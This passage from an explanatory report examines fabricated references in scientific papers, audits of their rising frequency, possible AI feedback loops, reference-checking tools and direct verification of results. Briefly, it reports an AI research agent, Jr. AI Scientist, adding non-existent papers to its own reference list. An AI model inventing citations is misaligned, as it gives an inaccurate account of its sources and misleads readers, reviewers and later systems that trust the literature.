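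Fabricated references are quickly becoming more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the audit found them in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from three preprint archives and PubMed Central. They measured the share of references whose titles they could not find in scholarly databases, then subtracted the share that was already unfindable before AI writing tools became common. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025 across the four collections, assuming the trend to August continued.

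In PubMed Central, the *Lancet* team found one fabricated reference in about 24,000 over the whole period, whereas Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is one in 370. Part of the difference is timing, since the *Lancet* figure includes 2023, when fabrications were rarer. The *Lancet* team also checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which many invented references may lack. *Practical Neurology* notes that the team estimated how many of its detections were correct but not how many fabrications it missed. The *Lancet* count is therefore best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues cover more kinds of reference, but their method cannot identify individual fabrications.

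Neither audit proves that AI invented any particular reference. The *Lancet* letter also mentions paper mills and deliberate misconduct as possible causes. But Zhao and colleagues found higher rates in fields and papers with more signs of AI writing, and *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an agent adding non-existent papers to its own reference list.

Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references that had passed review at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one. Most affected papers have only a few such references. Each leaves a claim without the support readers think it has, though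 it does not make the paper's own results false.

### Whether the problem feeds itself

A feedback loop exists only if AI helps add poor papers to the literature and those papers then cause later AI systems to produce more poor papers. The first is happening. Spick and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both expect the second, but neither group tested it.

How dangerous a loop would be depends on how many new unreliable papers each one causes. If that number is *r* and stays below 1, one original paper eventually leads to this many in total, including itself:

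total = 1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If *r* is 0.2, the total is 1.25, so the loop adds only a quarter to the original problem. If *r* is 0.5, the loop doubles the problem, and if *r* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing. None of the studies described here estimates *r*. The surge in NHANES papers is not enough to estimate it, because the surge could have happened because papers became easier to write, even if no author or model relied on an earlier bad paper.

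Invented references may affect training less than Zhao and colleagues fear. Gracia checked 3,001 papers in peS2o, a large scientific training corpus, and found reference lists in only 3. A model trained on that corpus would rarely see an invented title, though it could still learn the unsupported sentence that cited it. Other corpora may keep the lists. Invented references can mislead AI agents more directly through search. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of non-existent papers listed in Google Scholar, and an agent could mistake a listing for evidence that the paper exists.

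Chauhan describes another danger, replication laundering, in which one AI system cites another's claim and later readers count both as independent confirmation. Chauhan acknowledges having no direct evidence of this yet. Paper mills already do something similar when they cite their own papers, but an AI system could do it without anyone intending to deceive.

### AI as a screen for untrustworthy research

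AI can also help find bad papers. Mo and colleagues propose a layered system that would check each trial for retractions, copied images and impossible statistics, then compare the published outcomes with those the researchers registered in advance. People would make the final decision. Many of the parts exist, but no widely adopted system combines them.

The GRIM test uses only arithmetic to check whether a reported average is possible for the number of patients. If 20 patients each give a whole-number score, their average can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.47. A program can run this check on thousands of papers, but it will not catch a forger who invents a full table of data and calculates the average correctly.

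Checking a trial's underlying data reveals more than reading the paper alone. Mo and colleagues cite an audit by editors of the journal *Anaesthesia*, who examined individual patients' data from 153 submitted trials and found false data in 44% of them. This rate applies to those submissions, not to published trials in general, but the audit suggests that AI screening would be much more effective if journals required authors to provide their data.

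Checking references should be simpler, but current tools raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five on 104 references, of which 33 had problems such as a wrong title or an untraceable source:

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
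| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

At RefChecker's rate, a paper with 40 sound references would receive about 20 false warnings. An editor could not reject papers based on these warnings, but could check the flagged references by hand. Badalova and Mayr trace many errors to badly extracted text and incomplete databases, which developers can improve. Preventing made-up references is easier still. Jr. AI Scientist retrieves every new reference from a scholarly database instead of writing it from memory. That should keep out nonexistent papers, but not fabricated papers that are in the database.

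### Where results can be checked directly

An unreliable paper does less damage when an agent can test a claim without trusting the literature. This is clearest in mathematics, where a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof by computer. A false theorem from a bad paper may waste an agent's time, but it cannot make an invalid proof pass. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

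In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents access to the literature and asked them to make progress in optimisation theory and the physical sciences. Within weeks the agents produced so much that the two researchers estimated a full review would take months. Lean confirmed several results, and the researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. This is good evidence that agents can do sound theoretical work, but paper mills are not known to concentrate in these fields.

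In laboratory science, experiments can similarly filter out false leads. Suppose an agent proposes 100 drug targets, 20 of which come from fabricated papers and have no real effect. Well-run experiments with the usual 5% significance threshold would wrongly support about one of the 20. The laboratory would still have paid for 20 useless experiments, but it would discard most of the false leads before publishing.

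That protection depends on someone running the experiment. An agent that only reads papers and writes a review has no independent test of its sources. An agent that searches hundreds of combinations in a public dataset and checks the best one against the same data also lacks an independent test. A direct test of whether a drug prolongs life can take years, and until it finishes, doctors and AI systems must rely on published trials.
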